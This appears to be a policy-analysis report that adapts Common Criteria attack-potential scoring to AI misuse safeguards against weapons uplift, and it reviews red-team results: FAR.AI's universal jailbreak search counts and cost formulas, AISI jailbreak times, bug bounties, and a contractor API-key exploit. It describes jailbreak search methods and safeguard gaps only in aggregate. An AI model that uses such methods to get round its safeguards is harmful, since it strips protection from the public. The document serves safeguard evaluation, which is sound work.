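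In *SoK*, a study of failed Common Criteria evaluations, former evaluator Patel (2026) writes that vendors often draw the evaluation boundary badly. If the boundary is too wide, the vendor must provide evidence about components it doesn't control, and if it is too narrow, the certificate leaves out parts that customers rely on. A vendor can also assign a security function to the product's surroundings, for example by assuming that a customer's directory handles logins. Each such assumption may be reasonable, but too many of them leave little to evaluate. An AI developer could make this mistake by assuming that a cloud reseller checks its customers' identities. The developer should either include those checks in the evaluation or state that the grade doesn't cover the reseller's customers.

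On most paths to a weapon, an attacker needs help with many steps, so a single bad answer is a poor definition of failure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a better basis. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the path. Testers try to get the model to answer the requests, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

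Suppose the set has 25 tasks, and the safeguards fail if an attacker gets answers that score at least 0.8 on 20 of them within the allowed time. Experts should set these thresholds. If most of the uplift comes from three of the tasks, an attacker who succeeds on only those three gains a lot even though the safeguards count as having passed, so the experts may also need to list tasks on which no success is acceptable.

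### Reinterpreting the five factors

The Common Criteria factors carry over with some changes of meaning.

| Factor | Meaning for a misuse safeguard | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Working time until the attacker has sustained help | Up to a day | Over six months |
| Expertise | Skill at defeating safeguards | None | Experts in several unrelated fields |
| Knowledge of the product | Knowledge of how the safeguards work | Published descriptions | Details known to a few employees |
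| Window of opportunity | Accounts the attack uses up | No limit on access | A hundred or more |
| Equipment | Computing and AI tools | Ordinary computer, public tools | Several kinds of purpose-built tools |

Detection affects both the time and the accounts. Under Common Criteria, an evaluator can rate an attack as impossible if regular patrols would discover the attacker before the attack is finished. But this doesn't apply to products that people can reach over a network, and a banned user can often return under another name, so it makes more sense to count the accounts an attacker loses. A banned account is like a smart card destroyed during an attack, because the attacker must replace it to continue. A three-week attack uses about eleven accounts if monitoring takes two days to catch each one, and about thirty if it takes 17 hours.

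Expertise here means skill at getting past safeguards, which a trained microbiologist may not have. Some attacks could also need skill in microbiology, because someone has to tell a sound protocol from one that only looks right. If an attack needs expert-level skill in both, it falls into the "multiple experts" category and scores 8 points instead of 6. Developers shouldn't rely on the extra points, though, because an attacker might be able to check the answers with another AI model.

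Knowledge of the safeguards is "restricted" if the developer shares it with outside testers under a non-disclosure agreement, and "sensitive" if it stays within particular teams, such as the one that trains the classifiers.

AI tools complicate the equipment score. Common Criteria accounts for people with little expertise using attack tools that others have made and distributed. An AI agent that searches for bypasses on its own would count as standard equipment if anyone could download it, and the expertise score would also fall. If the attacker had to build the agent, it could count as bespoke. Evaluators face the same issue with ordinary products, and *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a panel at the ICCC in Rome, included how AI affects attack potential calculations among its topics.

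### Scoring a hypothetical bypass

Suppose an expert takes three weeks to find a bypass that gives sustained help, as defined above. The expert uses only public information, loses thirty accounts to bans and needs specialised computing tools.

| Factor | Effort | Official points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Public | 0 |
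| Window of opportunity | Thirty accounts, access for less than a month | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

A score of 18 is in the Moderate band, so the service meets AVA_VAN.3 and fails AVA_VAN.4. Without the bans, access would be unlimited and the total would drop to 14, or lower if the expert could also work faster. The score applies to someone who has to find the bypass, not to someone who receives working instructions.

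If the search had taken five weeks, the official score for elapsed time would rise from 4 to 7 points. The score for window of opportunity would rise from 4 to 10, because needing access for at least a month counts as difficult. The total would be 27, which is Beyond High, so two more weeks of searching would take the service from failing AVA_VAN.4 to passing AVA_VAN.5.

The jump is so large because the general table counts time twice, as elapsed time and as days of access. This makes sense for equipment in a guarded building, where each extra day of access increases the chance of discovery, but less so for an online service, where the number of accounts the attacker loses already reflects the monitoring. The smart card scheme avoids double counting by using the number of samples instead of days of access. If an evaluator similarly counts accounts instead of days, the five-week attack scores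 21, which is High, and the three-week attack still scores 18. Common Criteria allows such adjustments for particular technologies.

### A level for each safeguard

The attack score describes the whole service and doesn't show how much each safeguard should contribute. A vector like the one in IEC 62443 can record that. A version for misuse could have five values, one each for refusal, screening, identity checks, vetted access, and monitoring and response, in that order.

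The values could follow the IEC attacker descriptions, with 1 for casual misuse and 2 to 4 for increasingly strong deliberate attackers. A 0 would mean the service doesn't rely on that safeguard. A biological foundation model that can't refuse requests would have 0 in the first position, so its developer would probably need a higher value for vetted access.

Until misuse safeguards have lists of requirements like those in IEC 62443, the vector mainly records the division of labour, and testers have to attack the safeguards to find out whether that division works.

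To check the separate values, testers also need to know which safeguard stopped each request. Patel points out that a test record can show that a product rejected something but not whether it did so for the right reason, and recommends that products record the reason. Otherwise, a tester might credit refusal training when a classifier blocked the request because of a single word.

Monitoring and response depend heavily on staff, so an attacker grade alone may not describe them well. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of industrial security, reports that the 2024 edition of IEC 62443-2-1 rates the parts of a plant owner's security programme by maturity, as initial, managed, defined or improving. A developer could use the same scale to rate how reliably its staff review alerts and close accounts.

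### Sample targets for the three attacker classes

In Common Criteria, a security target can specify the level of each factor that attackers possess, instead of only an overall band. A developer can therefore describe an attacker class by setting a limit for each factor. The table shows each factor's points in brackets. For the window of opportunity, it counts only accounts.

| | Novice | Skilled individual | State programme |
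|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | Four weeks (4) | Three months (10) | Over six months (19) |
| Skill at defeating safeguards | None (0) | Proficient (3) | Experts in several fields (8) |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Public (0) | Public (0) | Sensitive (7) |
| Accounts | Under 10 (1) | Under 100 (4) | 100 or more (10) |
| Tools | Standard (0) | Standard (0) | Bespoke (7) |
| **Total points** | **5** | **17** | **51** |
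| Attack potential to withstand | Basic | Moderate | Beyond High |
| Vector | (2,2,1,2,2) | (2,3,3,3,3) | (2,4,3,4,4) |
| Allowed failure | 1 in 50 participants | 1 in 20 teams | No testable rate |

To meet the novice target, the service must have no known bypass that scores below 10, so it could still meet the target despite the 18-point bypass. Identity checks are set only at level 1 because a novice who can't get past the other safeguards gains little from a second account.

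Showing that attackers succeed no more often than the target allows takes a large test. If fifty novices all fail, their true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 2%, the developer would need 149 participants and no successes.

The skilled individual target requires every known bypass to score at least 20, so a safeguard with the 18-point bypass misses the target. But that bypass took an expert with specialised tools, and the skilled individual in the table is not an expert and has only ordinary tools. Adding the points assumes that a proficient person with ordinary tools could compensate by working for three months instead of three weeks. That assumption may be wrong, and only a test with such people would show whether it is.

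Refusal stays at 2 in this target because screening can catch much of what refusal training misses. Raising vetted access to 3 is harder than it looks because an attacker who is a trained microbiologist may have real qualifications. The developer would need to confirm the research project with the institution as well as check the person's degree.

The state programme's 51 points are about twice the threshold for Beyond High, and Common Criteria has no evaluation level for such an attacker. A developer can't credibly claim to have met the targets in this column, but can use them for planning, for instance by restricting the most dangerous capabilities to institutions it has inspected. Identity checks are at 3 because a government can issue genuine documents in false names, so stricter document checks would help little.

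Even for the weaker classes, a pass covers only known bypasses. Patel gives the example of ROCA, a cryptographic flaw that researchers found in chips certified at high assurance levels as resistant to High attack potential.

### Where the translation strains

A language model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so a single trial doesn't show whether a bypass works. Repeating each request shows how often it fails, and evaluators can convert those failures into attacker effort. Suppose a bypass works on one attempt in five and the attacker needs 20 answers. This takes 100 attempts on average, of which 80 fail. If the developer bans an account after 20 failed attempts, the attacker uses up four accounts. This calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but some may fail every time, so each task needs its own results. Common Criteria's basic points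 don't include luck, although an evaluator may change a rating if an attack relies on an unlikely event.

Patel explains that ordinary product evaluations depend on claims that testers can list and check one by one, such as the encryption methods a product supports. A classifier's learned behaviour can't be listed this way, and it isn't clear what a formal requirement for it should state. Scoring the effort needed for a bypass avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a complete description of the classifier. But testers still use only a sample of harmful requests, and the safeguards may be weaker on tasks outside it.

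Frequent updates are a more serious difficulty. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version in one configuration, and an evaluation takes months or years. The example developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to close known jailbreaks, so a certificate would be out of date before the evaluation was finished. Patel discusses two possible ways to certify products that change continuously. An evaluator could certify the process that produces new versions and test a sample of them, or certify a small, stable core and accept changes around it. Neither is ready for use in a certification scheme.

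For a misuse safeguard, the stable core might be the account system and the monitoring rules, and testers would attack the whole service again after each major change to the model or classifiers. A grade would carry a date and expire if the developer didn't repeat the tests. Developers of hosted services have one advantage over smart card manufacturers because they can repair every copy at once.

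Both standards also assume that an attacker must gain access the owner would rather deny, but a public AI service admits almost anyone. Counting lost accounts partly addresses this, as does dividing the service into zones, which IEC 62443 does for a plant. The public zone might have the vector (2,3,3,3,3), while a zone for vetted researchers might have (0,1,3,3,3), with refusal switched off for their field and screening relaxed. Researchers' accounts would then be worth stealing, so the service would have to check identity at every login as well as at registration.

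Zones also reduce the burden on legitimate researchers, which neither standard's attacker grades take into account. A classifier that blocked every biology request would score very well on resisting attacks, so the target needs a second limit, such as wrongly blocking at most 1% of a set of requests written by working biologists. A developer would have to meet both limits with the same settings, because the results would be meaningless if it used strict settings for the attack test and relaxed ones for ordinary use. If no setting meets both, the developer can improve the safeguards, move more capabilities into the vetted zone, or openly accept a weaker target. Zones don't help people who have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

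### FRAME: ranking threats to machine-learning systems

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a method that needs much less work from the developer. The system's owner picks one type of attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. A language model then adapts a questionnaire to the system, so that the owner can fill it in without being an expert in attacks on machine learning. The answers describe, on scales from 0 to 1, how feasible different attacks are for that attacker and how much damage they would do.

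FRAME does the rest automatically by linking each type of attack to the conditions it needs, looking up success rates from published experiments on similar systems, and ranking the risks. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and report strong agreement with experts.

FRAME considers one attacker at a time, which suits attacker classes, and it uses experimental success rates, which improve on points that nobody has tested. But it measures damage to the system's integrity, privacy and availability, such as the harm done if an attack causes wrong outputs. In weapons misuse, the worst result is an accurate output that reaches the wrong person. FRAME also ranks risks without setting a pass mark, so it can help a developer decide what to fix first but not when the safeguards are strong enough.

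### A safety case based on measured effort

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is a stronger alternative because it connects the effort needed to bypass safeguards to an estimate of risk. It argues that targeted measures control a model's dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes this kind of safety case from those that argue the model lacks the ability.

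The developer first pays a red team to get the harmful requests answered and plots how many answers each member obtains against the time spent. Members may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them, as real misusers could. They keep their accounts during the main test, because constant bans would interrupt the search and make the results erratic. The developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their results. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try. Bans and searching are both measured in time, so the developer doesn't have to decide how many points a lost account is worth.

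The developer then estimates the annual risk R from the number of attempts per year, a, the damage from each success, D, and two curves:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success for someone who has invested time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. Safeguards delay progress. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. With them, the same progress also takes the time E(r) that the red team needed to evade them:

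p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

The model's contribution to risk is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model at all.

In an invented example, building a weapon takes 100 requests to a model. At five requests a day, that is 20 days of work, and an attempt that lasts that long has a 10% chance of success. If there are ten attempts a year and half last at least 20 days, an unprotected model leads to 0.5 successes a year. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days and only one attempt in ten lasts the full 60, the figure falls to 0.1. If there would be 0.02 successes a year without the model, the model adds 0.08, and multiplying this by D gives the added harm.

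The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, and keeps testing after release. If the risk is about to exceed the threshold, the developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is fast enough. With their example values, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices still need time to complete an attempt. They note that the method doesn't work well for harms that someone could cause within days or with only a few requests.

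Unlike an attacker grade, this approach can show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also works better than a certificate when safeguards change. But it needs estimates of how many people will attempt misuse, how long they will persist and how much damage they will do, which grading by attacker is meant to avoid. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious estimates but warn that too much caution produces false alarms and burdens developers unnecessarily.

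The safety case doesn't remove attacker classes completely either. It covers people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer has to argue separately that the model doesn't significantly raise the risk in any other way. That would be hard for a model that also helps trained microbiologists. An estimate of how many state programmes will make an attempt each year would also be little better than a guess.

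A developer could use the same red-team results for both methods. If experts need three weeks to get 20 of the 25 tasks answered, that result gives both the elapsed time for the attack score and a point on the curve E(r). The developer can use the attack score to check whether the service meets its target for a particular class and, for novices, use the risk model to help judge whether that target was strict enough.

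## Testing how much effort current safeguards withstand

A developer checking a safeguard against a design target needs to know how much effort a successful attack takes. Several organisations publish measurements of this, but in different units, including dollars per jailbreak, hours of expert work and percentages of unsafe answers. None of them calculates an attack potential, so anyone who wants a grade has to work out which of the five factors each measurement covers.

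### FAR.AI's July 2026 tests

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on the leading models of four developers. The testers built these attacks from 67 known techniques, most of them from public sources (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The techniques can be combined in more than a hundred million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

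The testers used 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. FAR.AI calls an attack that passes the last round a universal jailbreak for that domain.

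| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models. In this domain, Grok 4.5 also withstood all the expert-guided attacks, ten of which had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3, or more.

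A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two and 0.5 on the third. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, the scoring had rarely counted a failure as a success (2.3%) but had missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% criterion. This makes the clean result in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro weaker evidence than it looks. The problem matters less for the Claude and GPT models, because the staff found no successes in a random sample of 200 answers from two earlier versions.

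### What the costs mean

FAR.AI gets the average cost by dividing its spending on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures imply that it spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 may be slight variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend to find one reliable jailbreak in a given domain:

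cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried

The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Survivors get a total of 103 requests, enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. If one candidate in ten survives, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate. The calculation also assumes the attacker needs more candidates if the successful ones are near-duplicates, since there are then fewer distinct ideas to find.

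Outside biology, this method gives costs of $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the first check would pay several times as much. The dollar figures depend on such assumptions, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

If no attack on a model succeeds, the method can give only a lower bound on the effort needed. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to 0.3% of the whole pool could still work, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 330 candidates on average. Timm and colleagues estimate that such a search would cost more than $14,200.

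This bound mostly reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tried. In biology, it is the same for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, and a larger test without successes would raise it even if the models didn't change. The pool has over a hundred million combinations, so even if just under 0.3% of them worked, there would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The bound also applies only to someone who searches this pool at random. An attacker could succeed with less effort by using a better method, or on the first day by luck.

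The dollar figures cover only the cost of queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't a market price. It adds that someone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks online in about fifteen minutes.

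### What expert guidance changed

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Someone choosing attacks at random would need to try about 56 on Gemini to find one that works, while someone following the expert's choices would need about two. This is a rare direct measurement of how expertise can replace other kinds of effort, which Common Criteria assumes.

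The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. The expert found no working attacks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result comes from one person who wrote 500 attacks without tailoring them to any model.

### A minimum standard based on known attacks

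FAR.AI used the same techniques to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, though it may still be insecure. FAR.AI considers the standard achievable because developers have already published and deployed the necessary defences. A model that fails therefore lacks protection its competitors have.

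The standard resembles AVA_VAN.1, where the evaluator searches public sources for weaknesses. It specifies the attacks a model must withstand but not who might carry them out, so it could be a first test for a novice target but not the whole target. It excludes attacks that adapt to the model's answers because they cost too much to run at this scale.

Adaptive attacks can still work on strong models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks and blocked nearly all of the fixed, disguised ones, but adaptive searches still succeeded on some requests. Success on one request doesn't make a jailbreak universal, but the study shows that the zeros FAR.AI reported don't extend to the attacks FAR.AI left out.

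### Results on newer models

The best evidence on a later model comes from its developer, OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four outside firms tested the model's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Unlike ordinary users, these testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. This counts as restricted knowledge under Common Criteria, so their failure is stronger evidence than a failure by testers without it.

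OpenAI's own searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of this automated testing used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or more than eight days on a thousand GPUs, counting only the computing that the tested model needed.

The card also reports how well the model resists repeated attempts, which refusal rates don't measure. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which OpenAI ran without the classifiers that protect the public product.

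SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards. This version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also allowed fewer harmless requests (95.3%, down from 99%). GPT-5.6 Sol had therefore answered about a third of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, even though it withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. The two groups evidently disagree about which requests are harmful, and SecureBio notes that the answers varied in how risky they were.

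There is less evidence about newer versions of the weaker models. The security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* place Grok 4.7 third, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. That suggests an improvement since Grok 4.5, but F5's index covers common jailbreaks and doesn't focus on weapons.

### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute measures how long its own red team takes to find a universal jailbreak. This time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the British government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The Institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

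In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, the head of the red team, reports that jailbreaking took ten minutes for one model and seven hours for another, with the models about six months apart. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, presumably because developers have concentrated their defences on biological misuse. More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to the engineering work developers put into safeguards.

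In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had recently obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This result and the earlier ones come from specialists with custom software, so they are weak evidence of how long a beginner would need.

A 40-fold increase wouldn't change the score in the general Common Criteria table, which gives 0 points for any attack that takes up to a day. The smart card table would add only one point for identification. Both tables suit products that take weeks or months to break. A scale for misuse safeguards would need smaller steps at the low end, because most of the progress measured so far is in safeguards that take a day or less to break.

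### Bug bounties

A bug bounty shows what a larger and more varied group of attackers can do. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company gave invited researchers test questions related to its threat model and paid for universal jailbreaks that got past its classifiers. The bounty and other red-teaming uncovered a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found remedies for them.

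Anthropic later used bounty results to judge the automated red-teaming system that met its goal in October 2026. It compared the system with human bounty entries on eight bounty questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, for 24 combinations. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and equalled it in one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

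Those weeks and months are calendar time, and a participant may have worked on the problem for only a few evenings. The comparison also shows only which attacker did better, not how much useful help either got. An outsider with an equally good system would score 1 point for elapsed time instead of 2 to 10 or more, so most of the remaining effort would go into building or obtaining the system.

Bounties can miss jailbreaks that people have found but not reported. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, explains that searching for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that the legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover such searches. Gleave adds that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and don't guarantee to act on them. A small number of bounty entries therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard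 is strong.

### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, measures how much known attacks increase a model's share of unsafe answers. Maple, Yucel and colleagues gave 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They then repeated the prompts using eleven known types of attack, with one message per attempt. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap.

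Models varied widely around this average. The gap was about 21 points for the three smallest models, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those three may be robust, but they may also have failed to interpret the altered prompts, or refused prompts that looked like attacks regardless of their content. The automated judges also tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Prompts about indiscriminate weapons had some of the largest increases in unsafe answers.

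The benchmark lets researchers compare models under the same conditions, but it doesn't record what an attack cost or how long it took, so nobody could derive an attack potential from it. The table shows to what extent the other measurements make this possible.

| Measurement | Factors it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's tests | Cost of queries; effect of expertise | Working time, building the toolkit, lost accounts |
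| AI Security Institute's times | Elapsed time for experts | Less skilled attackers, lost accounts, cost of tools |
| Anthropic's bounty comparison | Elapsed time, in calendar days | Hours worked, participants' skill, lost accounts |
| OpenAI's outside testers | Knowledge of the safeguards (restricted) | Time taken, lost accounts |
| OpenAI's automated searches | Computing, with inside knowledge | The attacking system's own computing, lost accounts |
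| MLCommons benchmark | None directly | All five factors |

None of the measurements counts the accounts an attacker would lose, although bans could turn a six-hour attack into one that takes weeks.

### When a jailbreak gives poor help

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a poor answer. The attack may distort the request so that the model answers an easier question, or it may make the model less competent. Anthropic reported in 2025 that some jailbreaks considerably reduced its model's abilities and were unlikely to give an attacker any uplift. Anthropic is most concerned about "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which produce detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a domain.

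FAR.AI scored answers for detail and relevance but not accuracy. Its staff counted an answer to a technical question as a success if it was specific enough for an expert to assess, but no expert assessed it. Suppose an attacker gets 20 detailed answers and four are wrong. A trained microbiologist might notice the errors, but a novice would probably find out only when the work failed. The same jailbreak would then give the microbiologist more usable help.

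OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak unlocks behaviour that its policies prohibit, then measures how much ability the jailbroken model has lost. For cybersecurity, it has the model attempt a benchmark of software exploits, where a program can verify whether an exploit works. No such automatic check exists for biological protocols, so testers must rely on expert graders or on answers they already know.

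Jailbreaking can make a model less capable, but researchers disagree about how much protection this loss provides. Timm and colleagues cite Nikolić and colleagues (2025), who call it the "jailbreak tax", and Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose newer work indicates that it disappears as models become more capable. If the newer finding holds, developers can't count on jailbroken models being incompetent, and FAR.AI's results overstate the danger only slightly.

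The 75% criterion is also a problem because FAR.AI sends its requests one at a time, while Anthropic expects attackers to need repeated guidance. A jailbreak that fails on a quarter of the requests may fail on the steps where an attacker is stuck.

### Protection that was switched off

These test results apply only when the safeguards are running. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off in the 133 million contractor chats that The Next Web reported on. In IEC 62443 terms, the classifiers' capability level was unchanged, but the level achieved in those chats was lower.

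Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. In August, the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic also disclosed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives programs access to its models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The method worked for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. This kind of attack requires a job with a supplier and some knowledge of its systems, and measurements of jailbreaking effort include neither.

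According to a news story carried by the broker Webull, Anthropic fixed the problem with the missing safeguards and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

### Which attackers the results cover

The evidence is most informative about attackers who use publicly known methods. The sample novice target requires that no known bypass score below 10 points. Suppose a proficient person could jailbreak Grok 4.5 within a week using public information and tools. That attack would score 1 point for time and 3 for expertise, so the model would miss the target. If the person had to build a toolkit like FAR.AI's, bespoke equipment would add 7 points, bringing the total to 11, and the model would meet the target. So whether Grok 4.5 is protected against novices depends mostly on who can get the tools.

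Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, which is consistent with the novice target. But the target also requires that at most one in fifty participants succeed, and none of these tests included novices. Most novices would probably do worse than FAR.AI's expert, though some might do better by trying approaches the expert didn't.

The results are less favourable for skilled individuals. The six-hour attack on ChatGPT would score 13 points, with 6 for expertise and perhaps 7 for custom tools. It would score 16 if the testers had non-public information. The sample target for skilled individuals is 20, so the safeguards would meet it only if a real attacker also lost at least ten accounts. That attack concerned hacking, and the five-hour figure for biological misuse is from late 2025, so neither shows how well the current safeguards against weapons would perform. The outside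 firms' failure to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra suggests that the required effort has risen since, but estimating the increase would require knowing how many hours they worked.

No test comes close to covering what a state programme could do. OpenAI searched for jailbreaks with computing power and inside knowledge that few attackers could match, and it found some. It thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take a lot of effort. Against an attacker who has the resources for the search, protection depends on how soon the developer notices a working jailbreak and closes it. In 2025, Anthropic said it aimed to close jailbreaks within days to weeks of their discovery, but none of these measurements shows how long a well-hidden one would go unnoticed.

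## Whether the classes fit people and states seeking weapons

Jailbreak tests measure how hard it is to get an answer out of a model, but not how much the answer helps the person who gets it. The three attacker classes put both on one scale and treat an attacker in a higher class as stronger in every respect. Past attacks, uplift trials and developers' records of misuse suggest that this is often wrong.

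### Evasion, weapons skill and the gain from AI

An attacker's skill at defeating safeguards determines whether they get help from a model, while their skill at making weapons determines what they could do without it. The gain from AI, or uplift, needn't rise with either skill.

In Musheno's account for CSIS, the ladder of resources and expertise leads to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The height of the gate reflects how difficult the harm is to bring about, regardless of how bad it would be. AI adds rungs, and the risk depends on how far the actor still is from the gate afterwards. In an invented example, the gate is ten rungs up:

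| | Rungs without AI | Rungs AI adds | Total | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 5 | 7 | Still short of the gate |
| Skilled individual | 7 | 3 | 10 | Reaches the gate |
| State programme | 12 | 1 | 13 | Was already past it |

Nobody can count rungs this precisely, but the example shows that the person who gains most from AI isn't always the one it makes dangerous. The skilled individual can build the weapon after gaining three rungs, while the novice still can't after gaining five. A better model might enable the novice to build it too.

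A state just below the gate may gain more from AI than the one in the table. CSIS cites work by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could lower knowledge barriers to nuclear weapons for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. AI might also make a secret programme less visible, but it can't supply the enriched uranium.

Skill at evasion doesn't follow the order in the table either. A state could hire people to defeat a safeguard but learn little from the model, while a novice might benefit a lot but be unable to get past the first refusal. But novices aren't always so easy to stop. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which four people, three of whom had never written code, used ChatGPT or a search engine to solve hacking puzzles. ChatGPT's safeguards made it less useful to them, but they found ways around the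 safeguards.

Developers have mostly concentrated on low-skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, finds this focus in its members' thresholds for cyberattacks and notes that highly skilled groups may get less immediate value from a model but could do the most harm. Anthropic made a similar choice for biology. It said, in a passage quoted by the news outlet WDBO, that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at novices. By this reasoning, the class of attacker a safeguard must stop changes as models improve, even if the attackers stay the same.

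### Three historical cases

Aum Shinrikyo was an apocalyptic Japanese religious movement with thousands of followers, some of them science graduates, and wealth commonly estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. It worked on biological and chemical weapons in the first half of the 1990s. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths, but its nerve agent killed about twenty people and injured thousands in two attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

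Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum members for a 2011 study and concluded that the group's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons programmes but distorted their development. Aum's case casts some doubt on the German railway guideline's assumption that money can buy missing skills. Aum had the money, but a secret group can't advertise for a weapons specialist, and Aum kept the work within a small circle of trusted members.

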